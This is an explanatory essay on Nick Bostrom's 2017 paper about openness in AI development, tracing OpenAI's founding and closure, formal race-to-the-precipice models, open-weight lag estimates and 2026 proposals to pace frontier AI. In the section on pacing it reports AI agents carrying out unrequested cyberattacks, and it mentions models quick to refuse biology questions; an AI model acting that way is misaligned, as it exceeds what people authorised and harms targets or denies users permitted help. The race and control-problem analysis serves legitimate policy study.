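# Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness in AI development, and how it reads today

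## What did Bostrom's paper say, and what prompted it?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Nick Bostrom asked whether the world as a whole, rather than an individual company, gains or loses when AI developers share more of their work. He was especially concerned with the period when someone builds AI that equals or surpasses humans at nearly everything. Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the time, a research centre at the University of Oxford that studied long-run risks to humanity. He knew of no earlier academic work that had addressed the subject directly, and he called his own analysis preliminary.

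### OpenAI's launch and a first reply

The immediate background to Bostrom's paper was the launch of OpenAI. On 11 December 2015 it introduced itself as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in commitments from its funders, including its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2015). It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. The founders wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015) posted a copy of the announcement the same day, in *OpenAI Announced*, for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In that copy, the phrase ends "as is possible safely". Both wordings circulated that month, and it is hard to say how much the founders meant by "safely".

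The two co-chairs were less guarded in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Altman promised that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone", which goes further than encouraging researchers to publish. Musk argued that the best protection against abuse of the technology was to spread it as widely as possible, so that no single person or small group would hold a superpower. Bostrom quotes this passage in his paper. Levy asked whether the plan would also help a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and collectively contain the few who are not, and that many AIs would restrain an occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried more about a single AI, vastly stronger than anything else, with nothing to counteract it.

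The blogger Scott Alexander replied the same month with *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on Slate Star Codex that begins with a parable. In the 1920s, a group of elites, afraid that one country might monopolise the atomic bomb, invents a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine. If it is built slightly wrong, it destroys a hemisphere. The inventors send instructions to every household to prevent a monopoly, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

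Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong villain, because anyone having usable control over the first superintelligence would be a better outcome than he expected. He instead imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good can win only by recruiting so much of the talent that the race is unfair. Publishing the design would remove that advantage, because Dr. Amoral could download it while Dr. Good was still testing.

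Alexander acknowledges in the essay that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, wide distribution does protect people against an owner who abuses a monopoly. His case depends on a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump from modest to superhuman ability, and on control being difficult enough that the testing matters. He supports the hard takeoff largely by analogy with evolution, which took some twenty million years to get from horned cattle to hominids with spears and then only tens of thousands to get to people with nuclear weapons. The analogy is suggestive, but it is weak support for a claim so central to his case. Bostrom's argument depends less on a hard takeoff, because it requires only that the leading developer's lead be too short for the safety work that remains.

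### From technical report to journal article

Bostrom finished the paper in April 2016, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*, and the institute issued it as a technical report (Bostrom 2016). The peer-reviewed journal *Global Policy* accepted it that November and published it online in February 2017 and in its May 2017 issue (Bostrom 2017).

The people Bostrom thanked for comments included Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who was working at OpenAI by 2017. Researchers from DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute were also meeting every week to discuss technical safety. These ties may matter to readers because the paper expresses reservations about the strategy of OpenAI, DeepMind's new rival, but Bostrom sets out his reasoning in full, so anyone can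 check it without knowing who commented.

### What a laboratory can share

Source code is the text of a program, in a language that people can read and change. Published science consists of papers and talks that describe an algorithm and how well it worked; a competent outsider can often rebuild the program from them, with effort. In deep learning, the technique behind most recent advances, programmers no longer write a separate algorithm for each problem, as OpenAI explained at its launch. They design an architecture that adapts itself to the data they feed it. This process produces the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which are enough to run the model and to retrain it. Someone who has only the code must find the data and pay for the compute, the computing power used to train and run models, to repeat the training. Having the weights avoids that expense. Bostrom's paper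 never mentions trained weights, which affects how it applies to the models that anyone can now download.

Unless he specifies otherwise, Bostrom uses "openness" to mean promptly releasing all relevant source code and platforms into the public domain, and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific insights. A developer can also be open about data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, each to varying degrees, so he calls openness "a vector with multiple dimensions". In 2016 the big laboratories were already very open in several of these ways. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code, and staff who changed jobs took ideas with them. Nobody was close to the maximum, which Bostrom illustrated with a laboratory that keeps webcams and microphones running so that outsiders can listen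 in on management meetings. He asked whether somewhat more openness than this would do good or harm.

### The economics of giving research away

Bostrom found it fairly easy to conclude that openness would be beneficial in the short term. Code and knowledge are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use of them leaves just as much for everyone else. Releasing them lets more people apply existing techniques at little cost. He expected the gain to be small because so much was already public.

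Over a period long enough for new research, incentives matter. If competitors can copy an idea at once, the firm that paid for it earns little from it and may not pay for the next one. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter describe a trade-off between static efficiency, the best use of what already exists, and dynamic efficiency, the rate at which innovation improves it. Monopoly profits reduce static efficiency but may fund innovation.

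Firms would still have reasons to invest without those profits. Researchers like to publish because a public record of skill raises their market value, especially for the most talented young ones, so a laboratory that lets them publish recruits better. Copying takes time, so even when no law protects an idea, its originator has a head start in which to profit, for instance by trading on the knowledge that a technology has just become feasible. A firm may also own a complementary asset, which becomes more valuable when the idea is free. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach its own inaccessible ore. The technique is profitable even if every other mining company copies it. Similarly, a software firm can give away a program and sell technical support. Original research also builds what economists call absorptive capacity, the skill to understand and use what others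 discover. If investment did fall, the loss would have to be weighed against the money firms save on negotiating patents and the work they no longer duplicate.

Bostrom did not think theory could settle the net effect of openness on AI progress, but he distinguished a rule imposed on everybody from a choice by one laboratory. A law, regulation or professional norm that pushes all developers towards openness lowers the return on research throughout the industry and may reduce total investment, so its effect on progress is ambiguous. Openness is more likely to speed progress when a single laboratory adopts it voluntarily, because everyone can build on what that laboratory releases while its competitors keep their patents and secrets, and most of their incentive to invest.

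The distinction depends on Bostrom's stated assumption that the money the laboratory gives up would otherwise have gone into consumption, not more research. This is a strong assumption for a laboratory that funds research from its income. He also cited a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which, for some parameter values, a philanthropist's free innovations crowd out so much commercial research that growth slows. Bostrom's best guess was still that openness by one laboratory speeds up progress, at least for theoretical work and improvements in method. He was less sure about a free product that competes directly with commercial ones.

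Bostrom thought faster progress in AI would be good in the short and medium term. He noted that better automated vehicles might save many of the 1.2 million people who die on the roads every year, and he cited a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that put the economic impact at several trillion dollars a year by 2025. He also listed concerns about autonomous weapons, surveillance and the fragility of systems that depend on complex software, but argued that each of these areas might also see benefits. He treated lost jobs and inequality as part of the longer history of automation, in which growth has far outweighed the harm. He called this a first-order approximation. It describes what to expect if AI resembles earlier technology, but he offered no separate evidence that it does.

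### Two problems, two standards and three pathways

Bostrom did not extend this optimism to AI at or above the human level, where he judged openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that those empowered by advanced AI use it for the common good. Solving one would not solve the other. For example, a tyrant could still misuse a perfectly obedient system.

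The assessment also depends on whose welfare counts. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if superintelligence would sharply reduce the death rate, each year's delay would deprive nearly one living person in a hundred of the chance to benefit. That is a heavy loss on a person-affecting standard, under which outcomes matter mainly for their effect on people alive now. Someone who holds an impersonal standard, which is based on total well-being over time and counts future generations equally, cares little whether superintelligence arrives a year earlier or later. They care much more about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

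Bostrom then considers three pathways by which openness might affect the two problems. One is faster progress. If superintelligence comes earlier, so do its benefits, and it might prevent dangers from other sources such as engineered organisms or nuclear war, but there is less time to prepare for it. He reasoned that safety researchers would share most of their work anyway, so extra openness helps them less than it helps the people who make AI more capable, and safety falls behind. He gives this pathway little weight because he expects a marginal increase in openness to have only a modest effect on speed. That is slightly at odds with his remark that, on the person-affecting standard, even a modest change in the date could matter a lot. The low weighting makes most sense on the impersonal standard, where faster progress also has both good and bad effects.

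Bostrom gives much more attention to closer competition. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them will be near the front. In his January 2017 slides, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom (2017) tentatively estimated the gap between the leader and the nearest follower at a couple of years with little openness, a few months with a lot of it, and zero in the limiting case. His chief worry was that a shorter lead leaves less time to pause for safety work. A shorter lead strengthens the race dynamic, the pressure on rival developers to accept more risk to be first.

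Closer competition makes it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits, which was Musk's point. It also lowers the chance of a singleton, a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom thought this could be catastrophic, because a world of many independent powers may have no way to contain a technology that favours attack over defence. He found Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check "quite problematic", because laboratories that share code will tend to build similar systems, which can have the same flaw.

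The remaining pathway, wider engagement, mostly favours openness. Outsiders with access to the systems can help make them safer, and governments that know what AI can do have time to plan. A developer that firmly commits to sharing the benefits also gives its rivals less reason to hurry. Bostrom observed that such planning requires knowledge of a project's capabilities and intentions, which people can get without seeing the code.

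### The verdicts

A laboratory can disclose some things and withhold others, so Bostrom ends his paper by judging each form of openness separately.

| Form of openness | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, doubtful close to the arrival of advanced AI | Existing techniques spread cheaply now; later, a closer race makes it harder for the leader to go slowly |
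| Safety methods and risk analysis | "Unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much else | Outsiders contribute labour and an independent view |
| Capabilities and expectations | Mixed | Society can oversee and adapt to what is coming, but in some models the knowledge intensifies the race |
| Values, goals and governance | Generally welcome | Projects with widely attractive goals gain support, and trust reduces the pressure to compromise on safety |

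Whether a laboratory should share its science and code depends on timing. If advanced AI is far off, whatever the laboratory publishes today will have spread anyway by the last stage of the race, so publishing it has little downside. A project might then start open and close at the right moment. In his 2017 slides, Bostrom summarises this as "openness for now" and recommends creating the ability to withhold science and algorithms until it is safe to share them. He recognised that this would weaken part of the appeal of openness, the assurance that nobody will monopolise advanced AI, because a laboratory that can withdraw its openness whenever it likes gives no such assurance. He adds in a note that a project that begins closed keeps more of its options if opening up later is easier than closing down later.

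### Early readers

Within months, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna drew on the technical report in *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016). She divided what a laboratory knows into technical information, such as papers, data and code, and strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards. She read Bostrom as favouring openness about strategic information in both the short and long term, but about technical information only in the short term. This slightly simplifies the paper, because forecasts belong to a category on which his verdict was mixed.

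Krakovna herself split the technical side further. She argued that papers and data are essential to research and fairly safe to share, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from them, since a neural network's results depend on many settings that a paper may not convey. She thought releasing all the code for a human-level AI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough compute could run it, but that releasing none would also be a mistake. She suggested publishing the objective function, the part of the code that specifies what the system is to optimise, and withholding the part that does the optimising, so that the public could check the goal. This would work only if the written objective shows what the trained system will actually pursue, which is far from assured for systems that learn their behaviour from data. Krakovna also called on the leading companies to draw up joint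 guidelines on what each should share.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a game-theoretic model of openness and began to turn it into a computer simulation, the institute reported at the end of the year.

A 2017 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, was much harsher. It cited both Alexander and Bostrom on the danger of sharing destructive technology. It argued that DeepMind had once had a comfortable lead and could have taken the time to check its work, but that OpenAI had become a credible competitor, which made DeepMind more dangerous as well. It also said that OpenAI's publications helped others who might care less about safety to catch up.

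However, the author thought it more likely that neither laboratory's research was leading to superintelligence. In that case, the harm was in where money and attention went. The foundation Open Philanthropy had just made its largest grant ever to OpenAI, in return for a seat on the board, and the grant was larger than its recent grants to four specialised safety organisations combined. The author conceded that research a long way from superintelligence is better shared than kept secret, which agrees with the half of Bostrom's paper that the post did not cite.

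## Does openness tighten the AI race and make pausing harder?

Bostrom objects to sharing science and code mainly because it would leave laboratories differing mostly in compute and data, so the leader would have less time to spare in the final stage before superintelligence.

He thought this could remove the option of pausing. Some safety work may depend on the details of the finished system, so nobody can complete it in advance. Suppose the controls take six months to design, build and test after the rest of the AI works. A developer two years ahead can do this and still launch first, but one only two months ahead would lose its lead to someone less careful, and perhaps its influence over what happens next. With enough developers near the front, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards, and a large group would find it harder to agree to wait.

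A short lead also makes it harder for a developer to adopt safety measures that might make its system less capable. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a close race, a developer using the slower system would fall behind. A developer with a big advantage in technology or computing power could accept the slower speed for a while, until researchers found a more efficient control method or until it had organised enough global cooperation to stop anyone launching the faster version.

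Both arguments depend on how the leader's advantage compares with the time safety work takes, and openness can change both. If outside researchers with access to the system cut six months of safety work to two, a three-month lead would be enough. Bostrom counted such help in favour of openness, but he did not estimate how much time it might save, so his argument does not establish whether openness shortens the safety work by more than it shortens the lead.

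### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which Bostrom cites, models the competitive part of this argument mathematically. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

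A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can still win by choosing a level slightly below *s* − Δ, which gives it a chance of success of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. To prevent this, the leader sets *s* = Δ/*e*, or *s* = 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

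For example, if enmity (*e*) is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the lead shrinks to 0.15, the risk rises to 85%. If enmity also halves, to 0.5, the safety level returns to 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 and the risk falls back to 70%.

This helps to explain why Bostrom thought a credible promise to share the benefits would make the race safer. In the model, enmity is what a team loses when someone else succeeds. A developer that expects a share of a rival's gains loses less, so it has less reason to gamble. Openness can therefore reduce enmity (*e*) as well as the lead (Δ). As long as the leader is choosing less than total safety, only the ratio of the two matters, so openness raises the risk if it shrinks the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity. A promise that a laboratory can withdraw at will would probably do little to reduce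 *e*.

Extra competitors also shorten the lead. If *e* = 1 and capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average gap between the top two from one third to one sixth and raises the risk from 67% to 83%.

Nobody can measure a real laboratory's lead in the model's units, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also has no outside researchers who make safety easier to achieve, and the team with the highest score always wins. It shows how a shorter lead could cause even developers who fear a disaster to take fewer precautions, but not how large the effect would be.

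### When rivals know where they stand

A laboratory can reveal how capable its systems are without revealing how to build them. Bostrom warned in a note that even this would intensify the race in one simple model, which Armstrong and colleagues solved for three levels of information. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

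Complete ignorance is always safest in the model, but public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. With *e* = 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private. Bostrom's note leaves out this exception.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. They modelled two states whose chances of winning depend on the gap between them and the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead brings victory. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 95% chance when it is 10. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In other races, states that learn they are far apart ease off, and this benefit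 outweighs the harm of states learning that they are level.

Their historical example is the Manhattan Project, which went ahead partly because the US government did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to help build the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

This supports Bostrom's mixed verdict on openness about capabilities more than it supports the warning in his note. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Recent AI models arguably fit that description, so disclosure could be risky when the leaders are close, but how decisive the AI race is remains a guess. They also found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's. This is a concern for AI if several developers end up running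 powerful systems, as Bostrom expected under openness.

### How far open-weight models trail

If Bostrom's argument is right, sharing will bring followers close to the leader. One way to test this is to measure the open-weight lag, which is how many months the best open-weight models trail the best closed models. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but outsiders can use a closed model only through a company's service.

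In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models lag closed models by four to seven months in hacking skills. AISI matched each open model with a closed model that performed about as well and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed similarly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on 70 short tasks with five attempts at each.

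The institute also had models attack simulated computer networks without human help. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test models on. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months, so it seems to have narrowed.

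The estimate covers only hacking, and it may slightly understate what the open models can do because the institute did not tune its set-up to get their best performance. It also does not show how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

AISI had not yet tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The model's debut alarmed Silicon Valley because its performance approached that of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But writing in October in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, Mantell and Stewart (2026) still put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. Epoch used its own measure, so the two estimates cannot show whether the gap had widened since the summer.

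Scott Alexander changed his mind partly because the lag persisted. In December 2015, he feared that publishing a design would let a reckless developer catch up at once. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he explained that he and others had not yet known about "compute, training, or scaling". They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with an open model could be a frontier laboratory. He now estimates the lag at about six months, expects it to last, and is neutral about open-weight models.

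Alexander says that people can use today's open models but not improve on them. This is too strong, since he points out in the same essay that anyone can retrain one to hack. He is better read as claiming that downloading a model doesn't give people the compute to build a better one.

Bostrom recognized in 2016 that developers who shared their algorithms would still differ in how much compute they had. He also thought a small group was less likely to control most of the world's computing power than to make a critical algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic, which wants the United States and its allies to keep their advantage over China, now calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. If that is right, sharing algorithms does less to close the gap between developers than Bostrom suggested, at least for those who cannot afford the hardware.

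### Where the pressure comes from

A lag of several months leaves some room for a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His main reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He argued that even an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

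In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself, though Amodei still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. Under his plan, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait in the meantime, according to Parekh's (2026) newsletter post *AI*, which drew partly on a Reuters report.

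A wait of sixty to ninety days is shorter than the time by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If the lag in hacking is a fair guide to the lag in AI research, a closed developer could wait that long without the best open model overtaking it. Its actual lead may be longer, because AISI counted from release dates and a company can use its own models before it releases them. Bostrom's six months of control work would be much harder to fit in, because it would take up most or all of the lag.

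The leading closed developers are much closer to one another. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The order can also depend on the task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that an earlier OpenAI model was two points ahead of an earlier Anthropic model on the main index but three points behind on software engineering. A company that waited 60 days on its own could therefore lose its position to a closed rival long before an open-weight model caught up.

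This suggests that openness accounts for little of the immediate pressure on the leader. In the race model with public capabilities, the leader's safety level depends only on the team in second place. If that team is a closed laboratory close behind the leader, the leader's safety level is the same whether the best open model is four months behind or seven.

Bostrom tentatively guessed that the leader would be a couple of years ahead in a field with little openness, yet the companies that keep their weights private are close together. Years of published research and staff moving between laboratories may have helped narrow the gaps between them, so they are an imperfect test of secrecy. Still, Amodei blames the race to the bottom on commercial incentives, which would exist even without open-weight models.

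Openness would matter more if the closed developers agreed to slow down together. Open-weight developers would then be the nearest competitors outside the agreement, and they could catch up within months if they had enough compute to keep going. A pause lasting the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain would therefore have to include them.

Some delays are still possible despite close competition. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training on a very large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the news. The company has also accepted a small handicap in its Fable models, which Astral Codex Ten describes as quick to seize up when a user asks about biology. These sacrifices are modest compared with six months of work or a hundredfold loss of speed, and Bostrom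 was writing about the final stage of the race, when the stakes would be much higher.

Anthropic has said that for a joint pause to hold, the leading laboratories would have to take part and be able to show credibly that they had slowed down. Scientific American reported this but also quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think the company really wanted to slow down. Developers could prove a slowdown without publishing code. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Armstrong and colleagues had also noted that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement requires, although ignorance is safest in their model.

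### Bostrom's later case for a brief pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds that, under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He had feared that openness would rule out this kind of pause. A late pause also fits his earlier point that some safety work may have to wait for a finished system. Amodei similarly argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Bostrom adds that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

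Bostrom uses the person-affecting standard in his calculations, counting only the interests of people already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest case, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it. The larger figure assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year. If launching immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

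The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. The simple case also has only two options, launching now or never. When Bostrom allows safety to improve with time, a delay is often better, though usually one of less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

The obvious objection is that the calculation's premise gives no weight to any of the future generations that extinction would prevent. Bostrom acknowledges his own 2003 finding that even very long delays can be best on the impersonal standard if they lower existential risk, and he leaves a new analysis on that standard for later. The comparison with surgery is also imperfect, because a patient agrees to their own operation, while a company that launched superintelligence would be taking the risk for everyone.

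The choice of standard also affects how bad a close race looks. In a note to the 2017 paper, Bostrom observed that closer competition is easier to defend if only existing people count, because the benefits are then more likely to be spread widely. For any one person, getting some share of an enormously rich future matters far more than the size of that share. Someone who accepts the premise of the 2026 paper therefore has a reason to tolerate the close race he had warned about, even though such a race could prevent the brief pause he now recommends.

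## Did OpenAI's closure follow the paper's reasoning?

OpenAI published most of its research in its early years and later stopped. This looks like the course Bostrom described, in which a project starts open, gains the near-term benefits and closes before openness can make the final race more competitive. But Bostrom warned that reversible openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that starting open may give up a useful option. He also thought early openness might bind a developer through a norm among researchers or promises it could not easily abandon.

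Whether OpenAI followed this reasoning depends on why it closed as well as when.

### What the founders wrote in private

The founders discussed limits on openness before launching OpenAI. In June 2015, Altman told Musk they would have "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. That November he proposed bylaws under which the board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Both messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails that became public through Musk's later dispute with the company.

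The clearest exchange took place on 2 January 2016, when Hassabis, of the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?*, warned him that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world, and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied that if AI improved very abruptly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He concluded that it would make sense to "start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. Earlier public copies hid Hassabis's name, but Internal Tech Emails (2026), in *Steve Jobs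 and hiring*, published the version from the trial record, which identifies him.

Sutskever wrote this before Bostrom's institute issued the paper as a technical report and more than a year before the journal published it, so he did not get the idea from either version. Hassabis is a link between the two discussions because he also commented on Bostrom's paper, but that is no evidence that the paper influenced OpenAI.

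Recruitment was another of Sutskever's motives for openness. He called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for that purpose in the short term, and possibly the medium term. Bostrom described the same motive but left it out of his assessment because he was asking what was good for the world, not for one laboratory. Recruitment mattered a great deal to the founders. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

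OpenAI's openness was never a credible commitment by Bostrom's test, because the founders had privately agreed that they could reverse it. Someone who had read only Altman's promise that everything the group developed would be available to everyone could not have known this. But the founders did not treat the caveat as a secret. In March 2016, another co-founder, Greg Brockman, drafted an answer for a Wired fact-checker saying that giving research away might not be the best approach in the longer term.

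### Closing in stages

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, comes closest to Bostrom's conclusions. OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but it expected "safety and security concerns" to make it publish less in future and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. It also feared a late race to build AGI that left no time for precautions. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping. Bostrom had suggested pledges of collaboration for much the same reason.

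OpenAI first acted on its forecast in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019). It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code. It worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

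Miles Brundage, one of the announcement's seven authors, had modelled openness at Bostrom's institute in 2016. But Bostrom worried mainly about rival developers catching up, while OpenAI worried about what people would do with the finished model.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in steps and published the full model, with its weights, nine months after the announcement. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next-largest version, so the final step seemed to add little risk. This gradual approach fits Bostrom's note about keeping options open, because OpenAI could not have recalled the weights after publishing them.

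In June 2020, with GPT-3, OpenAI began selling access to its models over the internet and kept the weights on its own computers. OpenAI (2020) explained that sales would help pay for its research, that few outsiders could afford to run such large models, and that it could cut off customers who misused the service. That September, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products. OpenAI had still published a paper on GPT-3, so at this stage it was withholding the model more than the science.

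That changed with GPT-4 in March 2023, when OpenAI disclosed what Bostrom would class as the model's capabilities but not the science behind it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gives the model's exam results and explains how OpenAI predicted some of its abilities from much smaller training runs. It omits the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety.

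Sutskever told Jeremy Kahn (2023) of Fortune, in an interview about the launch, that OpenAI was keeping the details secret primarily to keep competitors from quickly copying its work. He said safety would become a reason later, as models grew more capable. He repeated this the following month in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), where he said the field was in "the competitive phase" and models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the deciding factor.

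His 2016 email shows that he had expected OpenAI to become less open almost from the start because of how powerful AI would eventually become. He gave a different impression in an interview with The Verge, quoted by Fortune (2023), where he cited the same reason but said of OpenAI's earlier approach, "Flat out, we were wrong".

### Money and timing

OpenAI's need for money had been growing since 2017. It had launched with $1 billion in commitments, but the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, OpenAI (2024) said in its March 2024 reply to him. The cost of research was also rising. In February 2016, Sutskever had thought that large computing clusters mattered less than the ideas of top people. By June 2017, he reported that the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed had become 10 to 100 times larger, according to emails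 that OpenAI (2024) published in December 2024. A month later, he wanted to increase the number of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, from 600 to 5,000.

OpenAI's need to pay for hardware may explain its move away from openness better than any argument about safety. Publishing helped it recruit people with ideas, but did not bring in money for hardware. In March 2019, a month after it announced GPT-2, OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise capital.

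Bostrom's analysis of a single open laboratory does not fit OpenAI's situation well. He assumed that openness takes no money away from research, but OpenAI needed the income from its closed models to pay for more research. He also imagined a developer choosing when to close by judging how near advanced AI was, whereas Sutskever said OpenAI withheld the science behind GPT-4 because competitors might copy it.

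Secrecy can still be the right choice when a company's reasons are commercial, because it may lengthen the company's lead and give it more time for safety work. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Kahn that the company had spent about six months after pretraining making GPT-4 safer and easier to use. It might have spent less time on this if a rival had been about to release a similar model.

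But Bostrom also pointed out that early publications will have spread before the final stage anyway. The best open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones in the areas researchers have measured, so other developers would probably have matched GPT-4 long before 2026 whatever OpenAI did. If so, withholding GPT-4's details protected OpenAI's business for a time but did little to lengthen the lead in a later race. It also denied other researchers the near-term benefits that Bostrom expected from openness.

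### A partial return

At the end of January 2025, a Reddit user asked Altman about releasing model weights. Altman answered that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and this was not its highest priority (Willison, 2025).

Six months later, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which it described in *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one could run on a single powerful GPU and nearly matched o4-mini, one of the company's closed models, on core reasoning tests. Altman said he wanted "to get AI into the hands of the most people possible", Fortune (2025) reported. He and Musk had spoken in similar terms when OpenAI launched.

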